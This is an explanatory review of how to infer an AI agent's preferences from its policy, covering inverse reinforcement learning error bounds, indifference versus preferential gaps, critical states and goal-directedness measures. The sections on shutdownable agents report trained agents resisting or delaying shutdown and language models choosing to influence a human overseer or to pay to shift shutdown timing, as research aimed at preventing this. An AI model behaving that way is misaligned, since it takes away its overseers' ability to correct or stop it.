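If the analyst assumes only that action values vary smoothly with the state, the squared error also depends heavily on d, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. It shrinks like N to the power −2β/(2β + d), where β measures smoothness. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 11 times as much in ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

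The step from policy to reward does not amplify error in the policy in these calculations, but it can in the method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. That method estimates the log probabilities with a classifier, then solves for action values by repeated regression. To get a unique answer, it first fixes the average reward in each state by assumption. Its error bound has one term for error in the action values and another for error in the policy, and the policy error is multiplied by at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If the policy is known exactly, only the error from estimating action values remains.

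The bound on the policy error also grows in proportion to 1/√p, where p is the smallest action probability. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the bound ten times as large. The same change in α raises Belomestny and colleagues' bound only two- to threefold for a long record. Both are upper limits, so neither gives the actual error in a particular case, but both are weakest when the policy is nearly deterministic.

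Both results also average the error over the agent's behaviour, which gives little weight to actions it seldom takes. The variance of a log probability estimated from n samples is about (1 − p)/(np), where p is the action's probability. Weighting this by p leaves (1 − p)/n, which is small however rare the action is. An inferred reward can therefore have a low average error and still be badly wrong about actions the agent avoids. When the question is how strongly an agent avoids an action, the error for that action matters more than the average.

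In the experiments reported with the classification method, reward estimates improved slowly with more data. In a simulated task where the action with a known reward was rare, increasing the number of trajectories from 200 to 1,000 reduced the mean squared reward error from 0.91 to 0.76. Both results used an estimated policy, so they do not show how much smaller the error would have been if the policy had been known.

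*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gets faster rates by assuming much more about the reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as coins collected and steps taken, and that any change in the weights would change the agent's behaviour, so unlimited data would determine the weights. The data are n independent runs of fixed length. Once n is large enough, the squared error in the weights shrinks like 1/n. Earlier bounds on how poorly the inferred reward explains the behaviour shrank like 1/√n, so ten times as many runs tightened them only about threefold. The agent does not have to visit every state, and if no weights fit its behaviour exactly, the method approaches the best available fit.

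The error in the weights comes from the gap between the average feature totals in the recorded runs and the averages that the policy would produce in the long run. In a deterministic environment, this gap reflects only the agent's random choices, and if the assumed reward class also contains the agent's reward, no method can do better than 1/n. Where outcomes are random, the gap also includes luck. Suppose the agent goes straight on 45 times and finds the payment of 20 on 27 of them, when the chance of finding it is one half and the expected number is 22 or 23. The method would then overestimate how much the agent wants that payment, although the extra successes were due to chance. Someone who knows both the policy and the transition probabilities can calculate the long-run averages exactly and avoid both kinds of error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are theoretical, and they leave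 tests on practical problems to later work.

Reading the policy does not reveal the transition probabilities. For cases where these are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues split the error in their computed reward into four parts. An exact policy would remove the two parts that come from using an estimated policy. The other two would remain, because they come from approximating the transitions and from solving the resulting equations with a finite amount of data. Engineers can often read the transition probabilities from the simulator's code when a program is trained in a simulator, but they would still have to collect data for a robot in a warehouse.

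### What an exact policy leaves open

Some questions can be answered from the policy and the transition probabilities alone. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kallus, 2025) shows that for a soft-optimal agent, the log of the policy can replace the unknown reward when comparing how well other policies would serve the agent in the same environment. In the maze, at a temperature of 2, the replacement reward is 2 log 0.45 = −1.6 for going left and 2 log 0.10 = −4.6 for going right. It is zero in the rooms, where the agent has no choice to make. Always going left therefore beats always going right by 3, just as it does under the original rewards. Kallus also develops ways to estimate such quantities from a finite record of behaviour, with valid measures of uncertainty.

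The stand-in reward is not the agent's reward, though, and it can give wrong predictions if the maze changes. Exact probabilities cannot correct this, because they are what the counting estimator would converge to with an infinitely long record.

Amin and Singh's experiments show how large the remaining error can be even when the observer sees an agent's complete policy. They placed simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's inferred reward averaged more than 5, even for the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried. Their agents revealed only the best action in each square. Action probabilities would have given the observer more information, but Cao and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy in one environment does not determine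 the reward either.

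## When does an even split of probability mean indifference?

Under a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy, an even split between two actions means that the agent values them equally, whatever the temperature.

Under a softmax policy, the difference in value implied by a nearly even split depends on the temperature. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 imply a difference of 0.08 at a temperature of 2, but a difference of 8 at a temperature of 200. Under an optimal policy, any split between two actions implies that they are tied, even a split of 99 to 1.

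All of this assumes that the agent assigns a value to each action and that only these values affect its probabilities. An agent may also split probability evenly because it cannot rank the options, because it does not know what they lead to, or because it likes to vary its choices.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Suppose a traveller can spend a week in the mountains or by the sea, and picks each half of the time. The mountain hotel then adds a free breakfast. If she was *indifferent*, ranking the two holidays as equal, she should now choose the mountains. But she may still pick each half of the time, even though she would always take the mountain hotel with breakfast over the same hotel without it. In that case she has a *preferential gap* between the mountains and the sea. Offering the breakfast to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference is called the small-improvement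 test.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, give the usual definitions from decision theory. An agent weakly prefers one option to another if it ranks the first at least as high as the second. It is indifferent between two options if it weakly prefers each to the other. If it weakly prefers neither, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are *incomplete*. These definitions don't specify how the two states differ in behaviour. The small-improvement test distinguishes them by behaviour, on the assumption that indifference is transitive, so if an agent is indifferent between the mountains and the sea, anything better than the mountains is also better than the sea.

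The table gives the probability of the first option in each choice. In the last column, the traveller is soft-optimal with a temperature of 2, values the two holidays equally and values breakfast at 0.1.

| Choice | Indifferent | Preferential gap | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains or sea | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mountains with breakfast or without | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Mountains with breakfast or sea | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

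No soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy can produce the middle column, because if the mountains and the sea have equal values, a mountain hotel with breakfast must have the same advantage over the sea as over the mountains without breakfast.

The improvement shifts the soft-optimal traveller's split only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.5125 before rounding. An observer counting her choices would need about 6,400 of them to reduce the standard error to half that difference, but someone who could read her policy would see the difference immediately.

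With people, it is more practical to vary the size of the improvement. As the hotel adds more, the traveller's probability of choosing the mountains should climb steadily if she is merely noisy, but stay flat over some range and then change if she has a preferential gap. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave people lists of questions in which one option stayed the same and the other varied, and allowed them to randomise on every line. Someone who is indifferent at a single point has a reason to randomise on one line at most. Most people randomised on most of the questions, over ranges of values that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large". This rules out simple indifference, but people with complete preferences may also randomise over a wide range to hedge.

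### Ignorance and hedging

An agent may split evenly between two closed doors, one hiding a payment of 10 and the other nothing, because it does not know which is which. Each door is worth 5 to it on average, so it is indifferent between the doors, though it prefers the payment to nothing. The small-improvement test cannot distinguish this agent from one that knows both doors hide the same amount, because adding 0.1 to whatever is behind the left-hand door gives either agent a reason to go left. Showing the agent what is behind the doors would separate the two cases. In a trained network, an even split can also be left over from the network's starting weights.

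People sometimes vary their choices on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery paid a number of tokens that depended on the roll of a four-sided die, and 20 tokens were worth a dollar. In the first part, each of ten questions came up four times, spaced far apart and without warning. One of the four repetitions also offered a computerised coin flip between the two lotteries, for a fee of one token. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. The experimenters paid for only one randomly selected round from these two parts, so students could not collect a portfolio of lotteries.

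Ninety percent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 percent did when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all of these changes were on four "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. One of these questions offered a choice between a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 or 90 tokens and a safer lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. On that question, 45 percent of students changed their answer between consecutive repetitions.

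Indifference is a poor explanation of these results. The average payoffs of the two lotteries in that question differed by 5.5 tokens, so a student would be indifferent only if her dislike of risk exactly cancelled the difference. In another question the averages differed by half a token, but one lottery paid at least as much on every roll of the die, and only 6 percent of students ever varied their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva also estimated students' attitudes to risk from an investment task, and found that the difference in expected utility between two lotteries was a much weaker predictor of varied answers than whether the question was one of the hard ones.

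In a final questionnaire, 79 percent of the students who had given different answers to the same question repeated in a row said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. During the experiment, 29 percent had paid for the coin flip at least once. An expected-utility maximiser would never do this, because a coin flip between two lotteries is worth the average of the two, which cannot be more than the better one.

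In one model that Agranov and Ortoleva use to explain hedging, the agent has several utility functions and judges each option by the least favourable one. As a simplified example, suppose that one utility function gives lottery A 10 points and lottery B 4, that another gives A 4 and B 10, and that a mixture scores the average of its parts. Either lottery alone has a worst score of 4, but an even mixture scores 7 under both functions, so the agent strictly prefers splitting evenly to picking either lottery outright.

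If B gains one point on both scales, an even mixture scores 7.5 on both and is still the best choice. The best split stays exactly even until B has gained 6 points. This agent can rank any two mixtures by their worst scores, so its preferences are complete, yet it appears to have a preferential gap in the small-improvement test. Offering to sell it a coin flip is a better test. An agent that is indifferent or has a gap can pick an option for free, while a hedger may be willing to pay for the flip. A refusal would be inconclusive, though, because a hedger may be able to randomise without help.

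The same behaviour appeared in shorter experiments with other students. When the stakes were ten times higher, half of them still varied their answers to one hard question. Thirty-four percent did so when choosing between payments at different times, and 42 percent when choosing between ways of dividing money among participants. But Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that shifting tastes could also explain their data, if people's tastes can change from one moment to the next, even between identical questions. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the explanations and attributed most mixing to stochastic choice. Incomplete preferences and a liking for mixtures of risks each had some support, but together they accounted for only a small proportion of the observations. Researchers therefore still dispute how much human randomising is deliberate hedging.

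### Indifference without an even split

An agent that is exactly indifferent may also choose the same option every time. Many programs calculate the value of every action and, if several tie for the highest value, take the first one listed. If left and straight on are both worth 9 and left comes first, the program will go left with probability 1. An observer could detect this by reordering the list, or by adding a small reward for going straight on, which would switch the choice completely. Language models can also favour an option for its position in a list.

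In games, an indifferent player may have a reason to mix its actions unevenly. In the game below, Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 1, 0 |

No pair of definite choices is stable, because one of the players would always do better by switching. But the game has a stable pair of *mixed strategies*, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 4(1 − p) from Left and p from Right. Column is willing to mix only if these are equal, which gives p = 0.8. Likewise, if Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects q from Top and 1 − q from Bottom, which are equal when q = 0.5. These probabilities form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player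 can gain by changing strategy alone.

Row therefore plays Top four times as often as Bottom, although each pays 0.5 on average. An observer who assumed a soft-optimal policy with a temperature of 1 would wrongly conclude that Top was worth log 4, or 1.39, more than Bottom. Row's probabilities reflect Column's payoffs. If Column's payoff of 4 became 9, Row would have to play Top with probability 0.9 to keep Column willing to mix, although Row's own payoffs had not changed.

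The small-improvement test is also misleading here if Column can respond. If Row's payoff at Top-Left rises from 1 to 2, Column plays Left only a third of the time in the new equilibrium, while Row still plays Top with probability 0.8. An observer watching only Row would see that improving Top didn't change how often Row played it, and might infer a preferential gap. To test Row properly, the observer has to hold Column's strategy fixed. If Column kept playing Left half of the time, Top would be worth 1 and Bottom 0.5, so Row would do best to play Top every time.

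### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues define an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if and only if it would choose stochastically, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. Under this definition, an agent that chooses X 60 percent of the time and Y the rest has no preference between them. They define preference by behaviour because they are concerned with how agents behave, in particular whether a capable AI agent with unintended goals would resist being shut down.

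This definition conflicts with the log-odds reading of preferences. The agent in the maze goes left with probability 0.45 and right with probability 0.10. By this definition it has no preference between them, because it sometimes takes each. But if it is soft-optimal with a temperature of 2, it values left by about 3 more than right. A soft-optimal agent gives every action some probability, so by this definition it would have no preferences. The definition suits agents whose training can drive the probability of a bad action almost to zero, though one still has to choose a threshold below which a probability counts as zero.

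One proposal is to train agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many trajectories that end in shutdown after the same time, but none between trajectories that end after different times. For instance, it prefers a long run with two coins to a long run with one coin, but has no preference between a short run with one coin and either long run. By the small-improvement test, this lack of preference must be a preferential gap rather than indifference. If the agent were indifferent between the short run and each long run, it would also be indifferent between the two long runs, but it prefers the one with two coins.

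To produce this pattern, they designed a reward function called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent goes through the same small environment many times, in a series of runs, without being able to tell which run it is in. When it collects a coin of value c in run i, its reward is

$$d^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here d is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen a trajectory of this length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the chosen length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short trajectory worth as much as a perfect long one. The first factor reduces the reward for lengths that the agent has chosen more than 1/k of the time and raises it for those it has chosen less often.

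Suppose there are two runs, two lengths and d = 0.9, and the agent always collects as much as it can. It gets 1 for the first run. For the second, it gets 0.95 if it repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. If it always chooses the same length, its total is 1.95. Alternating would give the highest total, but the agent cannot tell the runs apart, so the best it can do is choose each length with probability one half, for an expected total of 2.00. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one run, every policy that maximises the expected DReST total chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

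They measure these two properties separately. With Pr(l) as the probability that the policy results in a trajectory of length l,

$$\text{NEUTRALITY} = -\sum_{l}\Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

$$\text{USEFULNESS} = \sum_{l}\Pr(l)\;\frac{\text{expected coins collected in trajectories of length } l}{\text{most coins obtainable at length } l}$$

Coins count for less the later the agent collects them. NEUTRALITY is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of run length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.72 for a split of 0.8 to 0.2, and 0 if the agent is certain to choose one length. USEFULNESS measures performance relative to the length chosen. An agent that always chooses the short run and collects the best coin it can reach in that time scores 1 for USEFULNESS, even if it could have collected more in a longer run.

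Their main experiment used a *gridworld*, a small grid of squares that the agent moves through, with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. The best reachable coin was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins, for 131,072 runs each, storing each policy as a table. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button, and averaged 0.20 for NEUTRALITY and 0.94 for USEFULNESS. The DReST agents pressed it about half of the time, and averaged 0.99 for NEUTRALITY and 0.90 for USEFULNESS. They went for the coin worth 3 when they had pressed the button and the coin worth 2 when they hadn't.

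Designers of a more capable agent may not know the most it could achieve in a given time, so they may be unable to calculate m exactly. To test how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues removed the division by m in another gridworld, where one coin was worth 1 and the other was worth from 0.01 to 100. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. They take this to mean that rough estimates of m would be enough. But a score of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 0.89 to 0.11, which is a lack of preference on their definition but a considerable preference on the log-odds reading.

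### From even splits to accepting shutdown

An agent that flips a coin between short and long runs might also flip a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that outside a gridworld, the agent will choose between *lotteries* over trajectories of different lengths, because it can rarely be certain when it will be shut down. They argue that a POST agent would not give up anything to shift probability from one length to another. If resisting shutdown always requires giving something up, the agent will not resist. Thornley (2025) proves that POST and some further conditions together imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is.

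The argument relies on the condition that an agent with no preference between two lotteries will not pay to make one of them more likely. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that broke this condition to a person who freely chooses to decide by flipping a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They describe the argument as plausible but somewhat speculative.

Whether the condition holds depends on why the agent randomises. Consider a soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 2 that values a long run at 9 and a short one at 6. It chooses the short run 18 percent of the time, so by the behavioural definition it has no preference. Now suppose it can either accept an even chance of each run, worth 7.5, or give up 0.5 in value to raise the chance of the long run to 90 percent, for a net value of 8.2. It will choose the second option 59 percent of the time. An agent that prefers even odds could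 also violate the condition, by giving up value to move a 90 percent chance of a long run back towards 50. DReST could conceivably instil this preference, because it rewards the mixing itself. The argument would work if the agent had a preferential gap, but an even split in training cannot show that it has one.

Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each gridworld, so no single agent faced all the choices in the small-improvement test. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained each neural network on 976 gridworlds and tested it on 200 new ones. On the new gridworlds, DReST agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, scored 0.75 and 0.77 for NEUTRALITY, while agents trained with the ordinary reward scored zero. The DReST agents were also better at collecting coins. They scored 0.74 for USEFULNESS under both algorithms, while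 the ordinary agents scored 0.67 with PPO and 0.64 with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the DReST agents' randomness kept them from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In 1,000 new prompts with different coin values, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, and never chose a worse option. Its average NEUTRALITY was 0.97, so it split its probability nearly evenly between the two within individual prompts, whatever the coins were worth. This is close to the pattern expected from a preferential gap, although a model that had merely learned to pick at random between the two best answers would produce it too.

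In a further test with 100 prompts, the model could choose to influence a human overseer. Doing so would increase its expected reward but reduce oversight, while the alternative offered more reward for a given trajectory length. The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91 percent of the time, and the DReST model 47 percent. The theory predicts that a neutral agent would never do so. With only two options, 47 percent is about what we would expect if the model had learned to choose between them at random, which is the original objection.

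In a revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues let two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. After DReST training, Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts in which paying was the most likely choice fell further, from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to zero for Llama. Always taking each model's most likely answer would therefore almost eliminate the behaviour, but if the models choose at random according to their probabilities, they will still pay about a quarter of the time.

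## Which states reveal most, and how should they be weighted?

An engineer who can read a policy has the log-odds between actions for every state the agent could be in. A simple reward function will rarely match all of them exactly, so the engineer has to decide how much an error in each state should count. A state might deserve more weight for any of four reasons, which often favour different states: the agent has more at stake there, the log-odds there are known more precisely, the agent goes there more often, or rival reward functions imply different behaviour there.

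### Three choices, weighted in four ways

Suppose a soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 1 sometimes chooses between an apple and a pear, sometimes between one apple and nothing, and sometimes between two apples and nothing. The run ends after each choice.

| Choice | Probability of the first option | Value gap | Divergence from an even split (nats) | Precision per sampled action, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
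| Apple or pear | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One apple or nothing | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Two apples or nothing | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

The divergence from an even split is log 2 minus the entropy of the agent's choice, measured in nats, the counterpart of bits for natural logarithms. It grows with the value gap, so it can measure what the agent has at stake.

The last column comes from the standard error of an estimated log-odds, 1/√(np(1 − p)). Precision is the inverse square of that error, np(1 − p), so each sampled action adds p(1 − p). Statisticians usually weight noisy estimates by their precision, but here that weighting ranks the choices in reverse order of their stakes. To estimate both log-odds equally precisely, an observer would have to see about 25 times as many choices between two apples and nothing as between an apple and a pear.

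If the observer can read the probabilities, all three log-odds are exact and this reason for weighting no longer applies. Weighting by p(1 − p) would then reduce the influence of the agent's strongest preference without improving accuracy.

The choice of fitting method can reintroduce the same weighting unnoticed. Many methods choose the reward function that maximizes the average log probability of the agent's actions. For small errors, the loss from a wrong prediction is then about p(1 − p)/2 times the squared error in the log-odds. An error of 1.82 in the log-odds can add 0.37 nats of loss on the choice between an apple and a pear, but only 0.03 on the choice between two apples and nothing. Someone with exact probabilities can avoid this by fitting the log-odds directly.

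Weighting states by how often the agent visits them makes sense for predicting its usual behaviour in the same environment. But the agent's preferences affect where it goes. An agent that strongly dislikes pits may keep well away from them, so this method gives very little weight to the states beside a pit, where its dislike would be most obvious.

The fourth reason for weighting states is that how much each one reveals depends on the question. Suppose one hypothesis is that the agent values apples and pears equally, and another is that it doesn't value pears at all. Both give the same probabilities for the two choices between apples and nothing. But the agent would take an apple over a pear with probability 0.50 under the first hypothesis and 0.80 under the second. Only the choice between an apple and a pear can therefore distinguish the hypotheses, even though nothing is at stake in it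 if the agent values them equally. That choice would not help if the question were whether two apples are worth exactly twice as much to the agent as one.

### What an even split rules out

If the policy chooses the apple and the pear with exactly equal probability, we learn that the agent values them equally. This restricts the possible reward functions just as much as learning that an apple is worth 1.39 more than nothing, because it rules out every reward function that predicts any preference between the two fruits.

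Evidence from sampled actions builds up gradually. Each choice between an apple and a pear favours the hypothesis that they have equal value over the hypothesis that pears are worthless by 0.22 nats on average. Twenty choices would typically multiply the odds in favour of equal values by about 87.

If the agent is optimal rather than soft-optimal, a state where it splits probability between actions is more informative than one where it makes a definite choice. A split reveals an exact tie, while a definite choice shows only that no other action is better. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) compares how often a policy would arise from optimising a randomly drawn reward function with how often it would arise from picking actions at random. In one example, an agent has two equally good routes to the same reward. The slightest change to the rewards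 along one route breaks the tie and rules out more than half of the previously optimal policies. A randomly drawn reward function is therefore very unlikely to produce a tie unless something about the environment makes the routes equivalent.

If a policy splits its probability evenly between actions in a state only because the network's initial parameters did, the split doesn't rule out any hypothesis about the agent's preferences. That state should get no weight in the inference, even if it would otherwise separate the hypotheses well.

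### Value gaps and critical states

Researchers first ranked states by what was at stake in order to teach programs, rather than to infer their preferences. In 2013 Torrey and Taylor considered a teacher program that can give a student program only a limited amount of advice. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two ways to spend this budget. Under early advising, the teacher gives advice in every state until the budget runs out. Under importance advising, it gives advice only where the importance of the state exceeds a threshold. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) gives the measure of importance as

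$$I(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

At the maze junction, where the actions are worth 9, 9 and 6, the importance is 3. This measure assumes that without advice the student would take the worst action. A later algorithm, Q-Teaching, trains the teacher to decide when to advise. The teacher gets no reward for staying silent. When it advises, its reward is the difference in value between the best action and a baseline, which can be either the worst action or the student's own choice. With the second baseline, the reward is zero if the student would have chosen the best action anyway.

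In 2018, Amir and Amir used a similar gap to choose which moments of a program's behaviour to show people, but they calculated it from the values under the program's own policy instead of the optimal values. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried the measure in a small version of Pac-Man. When the task was to eat food, the measure picked out positions right next to the food, because eating it is worth much more than moving away. A player hardly needs guidance in these positions. They are also of limited use for inferring a reward, since Pac-Man would eat a pellet beside him under any reward function that makes food valuable enough.

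Importance has to depend on differences in value between actions, as it does in this measure, and not on how much the values themselves vary. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows why in a one-decision example. The state consists of two numbers, S₁ and S₂, each between −1 and 1. The agent picks an action a in the same range and receives a reward of 100S₂ + aS₁. The best action is 1 if S₁ is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the policy doesn't depend on S₂. But a method that selects the number with the largest effect on the action value will pick S₂. The best and worst actions differ in value by 2|S₁|, because the 100S₂ term is the same for every action and cancels.

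Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot. They call a state *critical* if it matters a great deal which action the robot takes. They give two definitions, each with a threshold t that the user chooses:

$$\text{policy-based: } H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) < t \qquad\qquad \text{value-based: } \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

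Here H is the entropy of the policy in state s, and |A| is the number of actions. At the junction, the best action is worth 9 and the average is 8, so the value-based measure is 1. If the policy is soft-optimal and its temperature is known, an observer can calculate this gap in soft values from the log-odds.

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a state has ten actions, nine worth 10 and one worth 0. The best action is worth 10 more than the worst but only 1 more than the average. At a temperature of 2, a soft-optimal agent takes the bad action less than once in a thousand visits, yet its entropy is 2.20, close to the maximum of 2.30. A search for low-entropy states would therefore miss one where the agent has a strong aversion to one action and is indifferent among the others.

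The policy-based definition also depends on how the policy was trained. Ordinary training can produce an almost deterministic policy, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with Soft Actor-Critic, a method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Even so, they found the value-based definition more reliable, because a policy may gain entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. One example they mention is action clipping, where the environment replaces any command beyond a limit with the limit itself. A policy can spread its probability over many such commands without losing reward, since they all have the same effect.

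They tested critical states on two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The two crashed at similar rates, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, a one-minute recording of each, or each policy's actions in random states. They then said whether they would take control in various situations. Those who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but with weaker statistical support.

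In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, 72 people saw either a policy's success rate or a set of critical states that Huang and colleagues had put together by hand. People trusted the policy much less if it took a wrong action in a critical state. Leaving out a critical state, or including one that was not critical, did not significantly change their ratings.

In both experiments, people already knew what the agent was supposed to achieve, so the results support using critical states to judge an agent's competence. They do not show that the same states are best for inferring an unknown reward.

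### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses divergence from random choice to score a whole policy. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. In a Markov decision process, the utility is the total reward over a run.

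An agent may pursue a goal without being very good at it, so they consider every level of expected utility that the agent could achieve. For each level, they find the policy with the highest entropy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies, with an inverse temperature β that can take any value, including negative and infinite ones. The score uses whichever of them best predicts the agent:

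$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the agent's policy, π_β is the soft-optimal policy for utility function U, and the average is over the runs that π produces.

In the paper's main example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which also gives a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so its MEG is 0.19, the same as the divergence for one apple or nothing. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, with β at minus infinity, because MEG measures predictability and not success.

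Choosing β separately for each utility function prevents the scale of the utilities from affecting the score. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability for a mouse that always goes to the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, although the goal would be the same.

To calculate MEG for a known utility function, MacDermott and colleagues start with a guess for β. They compute the soft-optimal policy by working backwards from the end of the run, then compare its expected utility with the agent's. If the agent does better, they raise β, and if it does worse, they lower it. They repeat this until the two match or β grows without bound because the agent is optimal. The objective has only one peak, so the procedure cannot get stuck on a wrong answer.

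If the utility function is unknown, one can represent it with a neural network and adjust the network's weights along with β. This search can miss the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

At each state the agent visits, the quantity inside the average equals the agent's divergence from an even split minus its divergence from the predicted policy. A state where the agent chooses evenly therefore adds nothing to the score of a reward function that predicts the even split, and lowers the score of one that doesn't. Suppose the agent with the fruit faces each of its three choices equally often. The correct reward function then has a MEG of 0.28 per run. A reward function that gives pears no value but is otherwise the same scores 0.23, even with the best β, and the whole difference comes from the choice in which the agent has no preference.

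MEG can never be negative, although an early proof of this was wrong because it overlooked that an average log probability has no lower limit. The corrected proof by MacDermott and colleagues sets β to zero, which gives the random policy and a score of exactly zero. The maximum over all values of β cannot be lower than that. An agent can score zero without acting at random. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half of the time, just as a random mouse would, so its score for pursuing cheese is zero.

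MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a goal worth 10, cliff squares worth −10 and a penalty of 1 everywhere else. Wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. They first scored epsilon-greedy policies. With ε at 0.1, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function they found. With ε at 0.9, both scores were below 0.1. The score of 2.4 may be low because these agents explore as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a soft-optimal agent would rarely make errors that lose so much reward.

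The second experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. In the first row, the best score the search found is lower than the true reward's score. If the network could represent the true reward, the search must have missed the highest possible score.

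An analyst who chose the reward function with the highest MEG would therefore conclude that the agent wanted only the nearest squares. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this as a general problem of how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An analyst can separate such hypotheses only in states where they predict different actions, such as a starting point close to the other goal squares in CliffWorld. MEG gives these states little weight if the agent seldom visits them.

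MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that two almost identical policies can have very different scores. If the policies differ only in the first state, they may still lead the agent into different parts of the environment and so be scored on different states. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a goal only through some intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the goal. An agent with a high score for reaching the cheese may therefore want something that the cheese leads to.

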